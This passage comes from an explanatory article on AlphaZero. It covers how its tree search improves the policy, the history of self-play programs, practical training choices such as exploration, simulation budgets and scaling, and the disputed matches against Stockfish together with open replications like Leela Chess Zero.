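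A player facing three stones now usually loses, since the opponent is left with one or two stones and nearly always takes them all. The network learns a value near −1 for three stones. After that, when searching from four stones, a single visit to "take one" is enough to show that the move is good. Correct values spread backwards from the end of the game, much as in value iteration, but only through positions that occur in play or that the network can generalize to.

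Silver and Barreto's framework, which covers methods from simple playouts to AlphaZero, explains this as generalized policy iteration, in which the steps of evaluating and improving a policy may be partial and may apply to one state at a time, in almost any order. In their account, AlphaZero does this at two levels. Within the search tree, each back-up is a small step of evaluation, and each PUCT selection uses the result to choose better. At the level of whole games, the search improves the policy because its visit shares are usually a better policy than the priors, and AlphaZero trains the network to match them. The final scores provide the evaluation. Since both sides use the search in these games, v estimates the value of the network playing with search, not alone.

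In the worked example, if the average values are correct, sampling moves from the visit shares after 800 visits instead of from the priors raises a player's expected score from 0.10 to 0.38.

### What the search is optimizing

DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT formula by hand, so it was not obvious why visit counts should make a good policy. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that they approximately solve a known type of problem. Among all policies y for the current position, the search is looking for the one that maximizes

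Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the priors, and adding such a penalty is called regularization. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / y(a) )

which is zero when y equals P and grows without limit if y drops a move that has a positive prior. The weight of the penalty is

λ = C · √N / (N + number of moves)

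so it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The more the search has seen, the less the priors count.

When a little more probability goes to move a, the objective rises at the rate Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a). This is exactly the PUCT score if y(a) is the visit share, calculated with one extra visit added to every move. Each simulation therefore adds a visit to the move that raises the objective fastest. Frankston and Howard point out that all the scores must be equal at the maximum, since otherwise shifting probability from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would raise the objective further. The search approaches that state by always visiting the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's score.

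In the worked example with fixed averages, the exact solution after 800 visits is 5.1%, 94.3% and 0.6%, almost the same as the visit shares. The exact solution is also no worse than the priors whenever the values are correct. The penalty is zero for the priors, so a policy that does better than them on the whole objective must have at least as high an expected score.

With few simulations, the visit counts lag behind the exact solution. After the first 16 visits in the example, the exact solution assigns the second move a probability of 71%, but only 31% of the visits have gone to that move. Grill and colleagues tested the effect of this lag on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own simulator. With five simulations per move, a version that used the exact solution scored much higher than the original, mainly because it had better training targets.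 From about 24 simulations per move, the two began to score comparably.

A very small search can even make the policy worse. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* warns that AlphaZero may fail to improve its network if it does not visit every move at the root. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the first two lose and the third wins. Drawing moves from the priors gives an expected score of −0.6. If the search makes only two visits, starting with the highest prior, it tries the first two moves and misses the win that a third visit would have found. The target then gives the winning move a probability of zero, so its expected score is −1.

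### What is proved and what is not

An idealized version of the loop provably converges. Silver and Barreto state that generalized policy iteration approaches the optimal values and an optimal policy if the program keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, keeps returning to all of them, and gradually reduces its exploration. Their result is for a single decision-maker. For a two-player game that always ends, one can reach the same conclusion by working backwards from the final positions, as with the stones.

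Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to a move whose visit share is at or below its share in the exact solution. They also prove that the gap between these shares shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but only if the exact solution stays constant. In a real search, it shifts whenever the average values change. The exact solution is also only the best policy according to the search's own values, so if the network misjudges the positions, the search will optimize for the wrong values.

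None of this carries over to the full program with a neural network, because training the network on one state also changes its output for others, which does not happen with a table. For example, a network that cannot tell two positions apart must give both the same priors, say 50% for each of two moves. In the first position, which makes up 90% of the training data, the search puts 90% on the second move. In the other, it puts 90% on the first move. The loss is smallest when the network gives the second move 82% in both positions. Although the search improved the policy in both, training then lowers the probability of the right move in the rarer position from 50% to 18%.

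The training data also depend on the policy. If neither side ever plays the refutation of a bad move, the final scores will keep making the move look sound, and the network will keep directing the search away from the refutation. Noise and random sampling of moves make this less likely but don't rule it out. *Learning to Play* leaves a comprehensive theory of reinforcement learning with deep networks to future work. The evidence that self-play training works is therefore experimental. For example, Silver and colleagues got similar performance from every independent training run.

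### From Samuel's checkers program to AlphaZero

Learning from self-play is almost as old as computer games. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began at IBM in the 1950s, scored positions with a weighted formula. It played against a copy of itself and adjusted the weights so that its score for a position better matched the score it got by looking ahead. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon from self-play using a neural network, which was trained to bring each estimate closer to the next one in the game. It played nearly as well as the best humans.

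Chess was harder. The preprint lists several programs that learned to evaluate positions, including Meep, which started from random weights, trained by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. But Meep relied on features that people had designed, and all these programs used their learned evaluation inside an alpha-beta search, where hand-written rules largely determined which moves to examine.

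AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also learned a policy. According to Scientific American, it first analyzed millions of moves by human experts, then improved through self-play. It had separate policy and value networks, took some hand-designed features as input, and used playouts in its search.

Two groups then had the idea of training a policy on the results of its own tree search. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published Expert Iteration, in which a fast "apprentice" (the network) learns to imitate a slow "expert" (the search). Silver and Barreto credit it with state-of-the-art play in Hex. That year, DeepMind also presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. According to DeepMind (2017), it took only the stones on the board as input, merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped the playouts.

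AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. It estimates an expected score instead of a probability of winning, because chess and shogi can end in draws. It does not use the symmetries of the Go board, which gave AlphaGo Zero eight training positions for every one it played. After each round of training, AlphaGo Zero switched to the new network for self-play only if it beat the best one so far by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero instead trains a single network and uses its latest parameters in every new game.

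## Choices in setting up the training

The AlphaZero training loop will run with almost any settings, and its loss can fall while the program learns little, so a builder has to judge each setting by the program's playing strength. This is usually measured by Elo rating, which is computed from match results. A player rated d points above another is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, so a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%.

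### Where games start

AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position. This needs no extra code and keeps the training positions close to those of real games. But the program rarely reaches unusual late positions, and each game gives only one result. A game of 19×19 Go often takes more than 250 moves, so the program runs over 250 searches to get one independent piece of evidence about values.

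Randomizing the opening is the remedy that takes the least compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program that starts half its games after zero to eight random legal moves. The program leaves those moves out of the training data because they didn't come from a search. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, samples the first few moves from its network's priors. It also sometimes returns to a position from an earlier game and plays a different move there.

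In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) test Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of past positions. Some training games start from the opening position and the rest from positions drawn uniformly from the archive. They tried archives of positions from actual games and archives of positions from the search tree. Across 30 training runs per method, every version beat AlphaZero, scoring 59–64% in Connect Four and 64–67% in 9×9 Go. A third of the way through training in Go, the versions scored 75–80%.

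Shorter games seem to be one reason Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero. In 9×9 Go, AlphaZero finished about 75 games per round of training and Go-Exploit at least 147, so Go-Exploit's network learned from about twice as many final scores. Go-Exploit's value estimates were also more accurate in games from the opening position, with an average squared error of 0.21 to 0.24 against AlphaZero's 0.29. But the gain was mostly in speed. Against a fixed opponent in 9×9 Go, all the methods ended with similar win rates, and in Connect Four AlphaZero could catch up with other settings if it trained for longer. KataGo's way of choosing starting positions helped only a little when Trudeau and Bowling tested it in Connect Four.

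Drawing starting positions uniformly wastes games on positions the program already plays well. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead restart from positions where the program's forecasts were wrong. For each position in a finished game, they take the squared difference between the search's value and the final score, and average it from that position to the end. Suppose the search gives White 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 in the last three positions before White loses, which counts as −1. The squared errors are 3.24, 2.56 and 0.25, so the first of these positions gets 2.02 and the last gets 0.25.

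Tsai and colleagues call this quantity regret, but it measures forecast error, not the value a move loses against best play. A position that the program evaluates correctly can still get a high regret if exploration causes a blunder later. To reduce the effect of such blunders, the method averages the stored regret with the new one each time it replays a position.

An extra output of the network ranks positions by their likely error, including positions that appeared only in the search. The program keeps the 100 with the largest likely errors and starts half its games from them. It chooses each with probability proportional to the tenth power of its error, so a position with an error of 1.0 is about 2.9 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.9. The table gives the results after training, including win rates against established programs (KataGo for Go, an alpha-beta program for Othello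 and MoHex for Hex).

| Game | Elo lead over AlphaZero | Elo lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero's win rate | Go-Exploit's win rate | Regret-guided win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The regret-guided method ranks first on both measures, but second place depends on the measure. In Hex, Go-Exploit's Elo rating was 38 points below AlphaZero's, although it won more games against MoHex. The Elo ratings come from matches against a single AlphaZero checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), so close rankings may depend on the opponent. The comparison also gave each method the same number of training positions instead of the same time. With the small network in these tests, each round of the regret-guided method took 25% longer, and an ordinary AlphaZero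 run could have used that extra time for more training. With a 15-block network, the overhead was only about 3%.

The results from that larger network are better evidence for the method. The network had already trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After 40 more rounds, it won 78.2% with the regret-guided method, 70.2% with AlphaZero and 69.2% with Go-Exploit.

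Tsai and colleagues also report that the average error of the stored Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the list to 0.296 when they left. Some of that drop would occur without any learning, because the program tends to do better the next time on positions chosen for an unusually bad result. A more convincing case is a Go position with only one winning move, where the program's win rate rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. In a similar position, it rose from 47% to 85%.

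Starting too few games from the opening position also causes problems. In Hex, when 90% of games started from the list, strength rose early and then became unstable. To detect problems with start positions, a builder can log the number of distinct positions and the value error at each move number. A network that has seen few late positions will judge them poorly, even if its average error is low.

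### How much to explore

AlphaZero adds randomness to its training games in two places. Before each search, it mixes noise into the priors at the root:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · p(a) + ε · d(a)

The noise d is a set of probabilities drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how evenly the noise spreads over the moves. With a small α, a few random moves get nearly all the noise. The AlphaZero preprint sets α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, so α is smaller in games with more legal moves. When Trudeau and Bowling tuned AlphaZero for fast learning, the best ε was 0.25 in Connect Four and 0.1 in 9×9 Go.

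Suppose a move has a prior of 0.001 and receives half the noise. With ε = 0.25, its prior becomes 0.126. If the move were still unvisited after 800 visits to the position, its PUCT score with C = 1 would be 3.6 instead of 0.028, so the search is certain to try it.

Exploration noise can distort the training target, because the target includes the visits the noise causes. KataGo and Braun both address this by forcing some visits to each candidate move, then removing from the target those that the search results did not justify. Adding this method to Go-Exploit sped up learning in Connect Four.

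The second source of randomness is the choice of the move to play. A temperature T turns visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

If the search visits three moves 41, 755 and 4 times, a temperature of 1 gives the most visited move a probability of 94%. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 99.7%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 77%. Many programs sample moves only at the start of the game and then always play the most visited move. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that the timing of this switch strongly affected how well their programs learned. It was the only setting they adjusted for each game. They switched after 15 moves in Connect Four and after 5 in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board.

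Switching too early from sampling moves to playing the top-rated one leaves later positions unexplored. In Trudeau and Bowling's AlphaZero runs on Connect Four, which sampled the first 10 moves, the number of distinct positions began to fall abruptly at move 10. Switching too late distorts the final scores, because sampling sometimes picks inferior moves. With a 5% chance of an inferior move each turn, a player makes at least one in 64% of games with 20 moves per side. The network then learns values that reflect these mistakes, and it undervalues won positions.

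Repeated games are the clearest sign of too little variety. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted the positions in Connect Four games between trained programs. At temperatures below 0.05, 75–90% of all positions came from a small set of games that the programs played repeatedly. Raising the temperature as far as 0.5 did not lower the probability of an optimal move, so some variety did not weaken play in Connect Four.

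The untrained network can also restrict variety before learning starts. Braun compared two chess network designs with random parameters. One gave its top three moves a combined probability of about 0.11, while the other put nearly all the probability on a single move, so they would have produced very different first games. Braun therefore adjusts the starting parameters until the priors are suitably spread out.

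### How many simulations per move

More simulations per move give better moves and training targets, but fewer games for the same computation. Braun measured the benefit by having one fixed chess network play the same opponent with different simulation budgets. It scored 32% with 200 simulations, 54% with 400, 66% with 1,000 and 75% with 1,600. For the larger budgets, doubling the number of simulations added about 81 Elo points. With 600 simulations, the search chose the same move as a search with 10,000 in only 72% of positions.

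These figures do not determine the best number of simulations per move for training, because games played with few simulations are more useful early on, when the network is weak. Braun's program starts with 300 simulations per move and increases the number in stages to 800.

Several ways of saving simulations failed in Braun's chess program. KataGo searches most moves cheaply and uses only a random minority, which it searches in full, as policy targets. In Braun's version, a quarter of the moves got 600 simulations and the others 150. The cheap searches took 43% of the work and produced no policy targets. In long games of Go the extra final scores can make up for this, but Braun found no sign that they did so in chess. (Trudeau and Bowling did find a benefit in Connect Four.)

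Another version predicted which positions needed a deep search. With the same average amount of search, its targets came closer to those of a deep search, but the program ended up 60 to 100 Elo points behind. One explanation is that the positions given few simulations were those where search changed little, so their targets only repeated the network's existing predictions. A third version stopped searches early and skipped 14% of the simulations, but training sped up by only about 3%, because most of that work had been running in parallel with the network's updates.

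Running simulations in parallel within one tree weakens the search, because each simulation chooses its path before the others have finished. With 100 simulations per move, running 16 at a time lowered the strength of Braun's program by about 235 Elo points. With 1,000 simulations per move, the loss was about 45 points, which is within the margin of error. Running many games in parallel keeps the hardware busy without this loss.

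Gumbel AlphaZero is a version of the search for budgets so small that the ordinary search can make the policy worse. It changes what happens at the root:

1. Draw a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution for every move, and keep the k moves with the highest g(a) + log p(a). This amounts to drawing k different moves at random according to the priors.
2. Divide the simulations equally among them, drop the worse half, and repeat with the remaining moves.
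3. Play the surviving move, which has the highest g(a) + log p(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is an increasing function of the average value.

*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge*, a chemical engineering paper from 2023, gives an example of dividing 200 simulations among 16 moves. All 16 moves get 3 simulations each, the best 8 get 6 more each, the best 4 get another 12 each, and the last 2 get another 28 each.

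This procedure cannot do worse than the priors if the values are correct. Choosing the move with the highest g + log p would be the same as drawing one move from the priors. The search chooses a different move only if adding σ(Q) puts that move ahead, which requires it to have a higher value. In the earlier three-move example, the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third move wins. A draw of two moves includes the winner 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough that the search chooses the winner whenever it is drawn, the expected score is about −0.03, compared with −0.6 for the priors and −1 for the ordinary search.

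The method also allocates the remaining simulations better, using successive halving. PUCT is designed to limit the value lost over all simulations, although only the final move counts. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) explains that successive halving aims directly at a good final choice. The training target changes too, because visit counts provide little information when most moves have no visits. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes targets built from the average values, using the network's own estimate for moves that the search did not visit, so those moves keep some probability.

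*Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the guarantee depends on accurate values at the root. These values are poor early in training. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) reduces a move's estimated advantage according to how uncertain the estimate is. The rule halves the advantage when the error in the estimate is typically as large as the real differences between moves. This improved Gumbel AlphaZero's overall results in experiments on chess and 9×9 Go.

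A builder can check whether the search budget is too small by comparing the training targets with the network's priors. If they barely differ even though a much deeper search would choose other moves, the network has little to learn from.

### Which network generates the games

AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network score 55% against the best one so far protects the training data from bad updates, but it also often rejects slightly better networks. In a 400-game match without draws, a new network that is no better passes about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true score of 52% passes only about 12% of the time. Until a new network passes, training continues on games played by the older one.

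AlphaZero always uses the latest network for self-play. This requires no test matches and puts every improvement to use at once, but a bad update immediately affects the new games. The risk is smaller when the store of training positions is large, because most of each batch then comes from older games. Braun's program also uses the latest network within a given network size, and requires a match only before switching to a larger network. It publishes new parameters every 500 training steps, because saving and checking them every 100 steps took too much time.

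With either rule, regular matches against a fixed set of old checkpoints are worth the compute. A network that beats its immediate predecessor may still lose to an older one that previous networks could beat, and the training loss will not show this.

The network that plays the games may also differ from the one being trained. Many systems convert the trained network to low-precision arithmetic so that it runs faster. When Braun did this to an ordinary network, the converted copy chose the same top move as the original in only 13–26% of positions. The remedy was to design and train the network for low precision from the start, and to compare the two versions before each release.

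### Whether to give the program the rules

AlphaZero uses an exact simulator, while MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, learns its own from experience. One part of MuZero's network turns the current observation into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and reward. A third gives priors and a value for any hidden state. The tree search works as in AlphaZero, but inside the tree it uses only these predictions.

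Training takes a short sequence from a stored game, feeds its real actions through the learned model, and compares the predicted rewards, values and priors at each step with the recorded targets. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for those predictions, so it doesn't have to describe the whole board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, so learning the rules need not reduce strength. It also works where no convenient simulator exists, as in video games played from screen images. Tsai and colleagues added their restart method to MuZero and raised its score in Ms. Pac-Man from 3,704 to 5,166. Like AlphaZero, MuZero can also search stored positions again with its latest network to refresh their targets.

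A learned model adds a kind of error that AlphaZero does not have. AlphaZero may misjudge a position, but it uses the rules of the game to compute exactly which position a sequence of moves leads to. If a learned model has a 2% chance of a serious error at each step, a line of 20 moves has only a 67% chance of being free of such errors. MuZero receives the legal moves at the root, but deeper in the tree it can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. The model is also least reliable for moves that rarely occurred in training, and search is supposed to find unexpected good moves among these.

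There is little reason to learn a simulator if an exact one is available and fast enough. Otherwise, one should test the learned model by running it on the moves from real games and comparing its predictions with what happened after 1, 5 and 10 steps. If the error grows quickly with the number of steps, it limits the useful depth of the search. Another warning sign is play that stops improving, or gets worse, when the search runs more simulations.

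### How much compute to use

Self-play takes far more computation than updating the network. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate games, and only 16 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, so self-play alone used about 45,000, 60,000 and 1.56 million TPU-hours, respectively.

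Training a strong chess program no longer requires thousands of chips. Braun trained one from random parameters on eight GPUs in two and a half days (480 GPU-hours), using 3.25 million games. With 100,000 simulations per move, it was about level with Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move, a much weaker opponent than Stockfish at full strength.

Scaling laws help to predict how much stronger a program would become with more training compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero programs for Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points until play approached perfection, and each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed to reach that point by about seven. Jones also found that training and search can be traded for each other. With ten times as much training compute, a program needed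 only about a fifteenth as much search at play time to play equally well.

In 2022, Neumann and Gros trained programs of many sizes for Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each run six times, and expressed the results as power laws. If playing strength grows as compute to the power α, a program with r times its opponent's compute should score r^α / (1 + r^α). Each tenfold increase in compute would then add 400α Elo points.

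| Exponent | Hex | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength by training compute | about 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Strength by network size, with ample training | not given | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Best network size by training compute | not given | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Neumann and Gros calculated the Hex figure from Jones's results. It means that a program with twice its opponent's compute should score 71%, compared with 59% in the other two games. They could not explain the difference. The games differ, and Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed. It is therefore safer to measure the exponent for a new game with a few small runs than to use one from another game.

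The last row of the table shows how to divide a compute budget between network size and training steps. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large, which leaves enough for about 2.4 times as many training steps. The best use of a fixed budget is to train a larger network and stop well before it stops improving. If the same law held for chess and Go, AlphaZero's networks would have been up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this, since those games are much larger and AlphaZero used a different type of network. A smaller network also runs faster during play.

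Neumann and Gros mostly used default settings when measuring their scaling laws, and warned that tuning might change the exponents. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) later reported that the best batch size and learning rate also follow power laws in compute. Fixed settings may therefore suit some model sizes better than others and distort the measured exponent.

A larger network can play worse than a smaller one. Neumann and Gros (2024) found that strength in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In both games players remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple endings occur often in the training data. The largest Oware networks became better at judging these endings but worse at judging openings, which matter more because a search can solve the endings. During training, their error on openings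 first fell and then rose, while their average error kept falling. With different training settings, Oware programs became stronger than the best ones in the original experiment, so the decline did not happen because the programs had reached the best possible play.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Many games repeat, or the number of distinct positions drops after the first few moves | Too little noise, or a switch to the most visited move too early |
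| The value error is much higher late in the game | Too few games reach or start from late positions |
| Strength swings widely while most games start from stored positions | Too few games start from the opening position |
| Players often lose won positions in self-play | Temperature too high for too long |
| Training targets barely differ from the priors, but a deeper search picks other moves | Too few simulations; Gumbel AlphaZero may help |
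| The trained network and the copy that plays the games choose different moves | Faulty conversion to low precision |
| The latest network beats the previous one but loses to older ones | Forgetting, or too small a store of past games |
| More simulations make a program with learned rules weaker | Errors in the learned model |
| A larger network plays worse, and its error on openings rises | Frequent, simple endings dominate the training data |
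| Cheaper searches barely speed up training | Another part of the system is the bottleneck |

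## What AlphaZero achieved in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero beat champion programs in chess, shogi and Go after learning from self-play alone. The evidence comes from matches DeepMind ran itself and from later results of independent programs that use the same method.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had trained for only three days, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), and had played 4.9 million games against itself in that time. A 100–0 score doesn't correspond to any finite Elo gap. But if the games were independent, we can be 95% confident that AlphaGo Zero's true win rate was above 97%, which means a lead of at least 600 Elo points.

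DeepMind then trained a version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten human professionals 60–0. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network on human games. This network improved faster at first but ended up weaker, so in Go the tree search eventually provided better training targets than human experts did.

### AlphaZero's matches in 2018

AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) winner; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero. Every program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish and Elmo ran on 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero each used one machine with four TPUs and 44 cores. The table gives Silver and colleagues' reported results and the Elo leads calculated from them.

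| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses | 52 |
| Shogi | Elmo | won 91.2% of games | at least 406 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | won 61% of games | 78 |

In shogi, AlphaZero won 98.2% of its games when it moved first. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because the opponent was a much weaker version of AlphaGo Zero than the one that had trained for 40 days.

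DeepMind tracked AlphaZero's progress during training with games played at one second per move. In these games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after two. In Go, it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. These times depend heavily on the setup. An earlier training run, which Silver and colleagues described in the 2017 preprint, passed the same Go program after eight hours. It needed more than twice as many training steps but completed about eight times as many per hour.

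AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its opponents: about 60,000 per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish in chess and 25 million for Elmo in shogi. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, searching about a ten-thousandth as many positions. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it won 46% of the games.

These ratios show that AlphaZero examined positions more selectively and judged them better. It did not necessarily use less computation, because running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than applying the hand-written formula that Stockfish used at the time.

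During training, AlphaZero rediscovered much of human opening theory and frequently played all the common human chess openings. ChessBase reports that by the end of training its favorite opening was the Berlin Defense, which human grandmasters also trust. It played less conventionally in other respects. In several chess games it gave up pieces for long-term advantages, and in some shogi games it moved its king into the middle of the board, against the usual principles of king safety.

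### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The 2018 match was AlphaZero's second against Stockfish. In the first, which Silver and colleagues reported in the preprint, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers soon objected to the conditions of that first match.

Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad had several complaints:

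- Each side had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed time per move made this useless.
- Stockfish ran 64 search threads, far more than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory where it stores positions it has already examined, was much too small for that many threads.
- The version was a year old.

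Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. He also called the "four hours of learning" highly misleading because DeepMind used thousands of chips during those hours.

Others complained that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good early moves. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, thought the match would have been closer with one. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little weight because he believed AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop. As chess24 noted, enthusiasts who objected to the conditions did not necessarily doubt the scientific achievement.

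Most of these complaints did not apply to the new match. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish used its settings from the 2016 championship final, including tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. It could also manage its own time, while AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
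| Thinking time | One minute per move | Three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72 and 0 | 155, 839 and 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| AlphaZero's Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. ChessBase described the second result as roughly the same as the first and put AlphaZero's lead at 104 Elo points, but the second match's score corresponds to only about half that. The margin of error is about 33 points for the first match and 8 for the second, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The original conditions probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but they don't explain why it won. DeepMind changed the time control, threads and memory together, so the results can't show which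 change mattered most.

Silver and colleagues addressed the earlier opponent's age and lack of an opening book by running extra matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won all of these matches, as well as one that started from the openings of the 2016 championship final.

In shogi, critics had also objected to Elmo's settings and small hash table, but better conditions made almost no difference to the results. AlphaZero won 90 of 100 games against Elmo in 2017 and 91.2% in 2018. It also beat Aperyqhapaq, another strong shogi program, and won against Elmo at the faster pace of the computer shogi championship.

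### What remained unanswered

The 2018 matches could not settle how to compare AlphaZero and Stockfish fairly on different hardware. Stockfish could not use TPUs or graphics chips, and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them, so no machine could run both at their best. One could instead try to give them hardware of equal price, power consumption or arithmetic speed, but each choice would give a different match.

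However, AlphaZero did not need a supercomputer to play. ChessBase compares one of its TPUs to a graphics card that cost about $1,200 in 2018, so four would have cost about $4,800. AlphaZero also won matches with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which partly answers the objection that its hardware gave it an unfair advantage.

A second problem was that nobody else could repeat the test, because DeepMind never released the program. DeepMind also never entered it in an open tournament, and published only 210 of the 1,000 chess games.

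Stockfish was also improving quickly. In early 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That is nearly three times AlphaZero's lead in the 2018 match, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. Testing a program against its own earlier versions often overstates its gain against other opponents, and slow games between strong programs produce more draws, which shrink Elo gaps. Stockfish had plausibly overtaken AlphaZero by then, but no match could confirm it.

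### Open replications

Outsiders could not test AlphaZero itself, but they could build their own versions from the published descriptions. Those versions provided much better evidence for the method than another match by DeepMind would have.

In Go, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, for which volunteers generated training games on their own computers. Researchers at Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 graphics chips, and it won all 20 of its games against top professionals. KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips, using about a fiftieth of the computation that comparable programs had needed. Like AlphaZero, it learned only from self-play guided by a tree search, but Wu changed both the network and the training procedure.

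Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is the chess version of Leela Zero. Volunteers started it in January 2018, before DeepMind had published all the details of AlphaZero. It first played in the TCEC that April, in the lowest division, where it lost 25 of its 28 games and won only one, when the opposing program crashed. Less than a year later it reached the championship final and lost to Stockfish 50.5–49.5. It won the next final, in May 2019, by 53.5–46.5, and another in 2020 by 52.5–47.5.

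These tournaments were public and neither team controlled the rules, so the results removed most of the doubt about whether the method could compete with the best conventional programs. They do not show that Leela was as strong as AlphaZero, and Leela also needed much more data over its lifetime. By June 2025 it had played more than 2.5 billion training games, over 50 times AlphaZero's 44 million.

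Leela's developers no longer follow AlphaZero's original method. They replaced AlphaZero's type of network with a transformer, the design behind modern language models. By November 2024 they were training most of their networks on data from earlier self-play runs, although volunteers' computers were still playing about a million new training games a day in June 2025.

### Neural networks in alpha-beta search

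Before 2020, the two leading kinds of chess program differed in both search and evaluation. Stockfish combined alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation formula, while Leela combined MCTS with a large neural network. Leela's success could therefore have come from its search, its evaluation or both.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers changed only the evaluation, adding a small "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE), a type that programmers had first developed for shogi. A normal chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can keep most of the calculation from the previous position and update the rest. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The first networks learned from positions that a search of moderate depth had evaluated.

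Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new evaluation won 24,193 and lost 8,543 of 60,000 fast games against the old one, a lead of about 93 Elo points. Stockfish still used alpha-beta search, so a program could benefit greatly from a learned evaluation without adopting MCTS.

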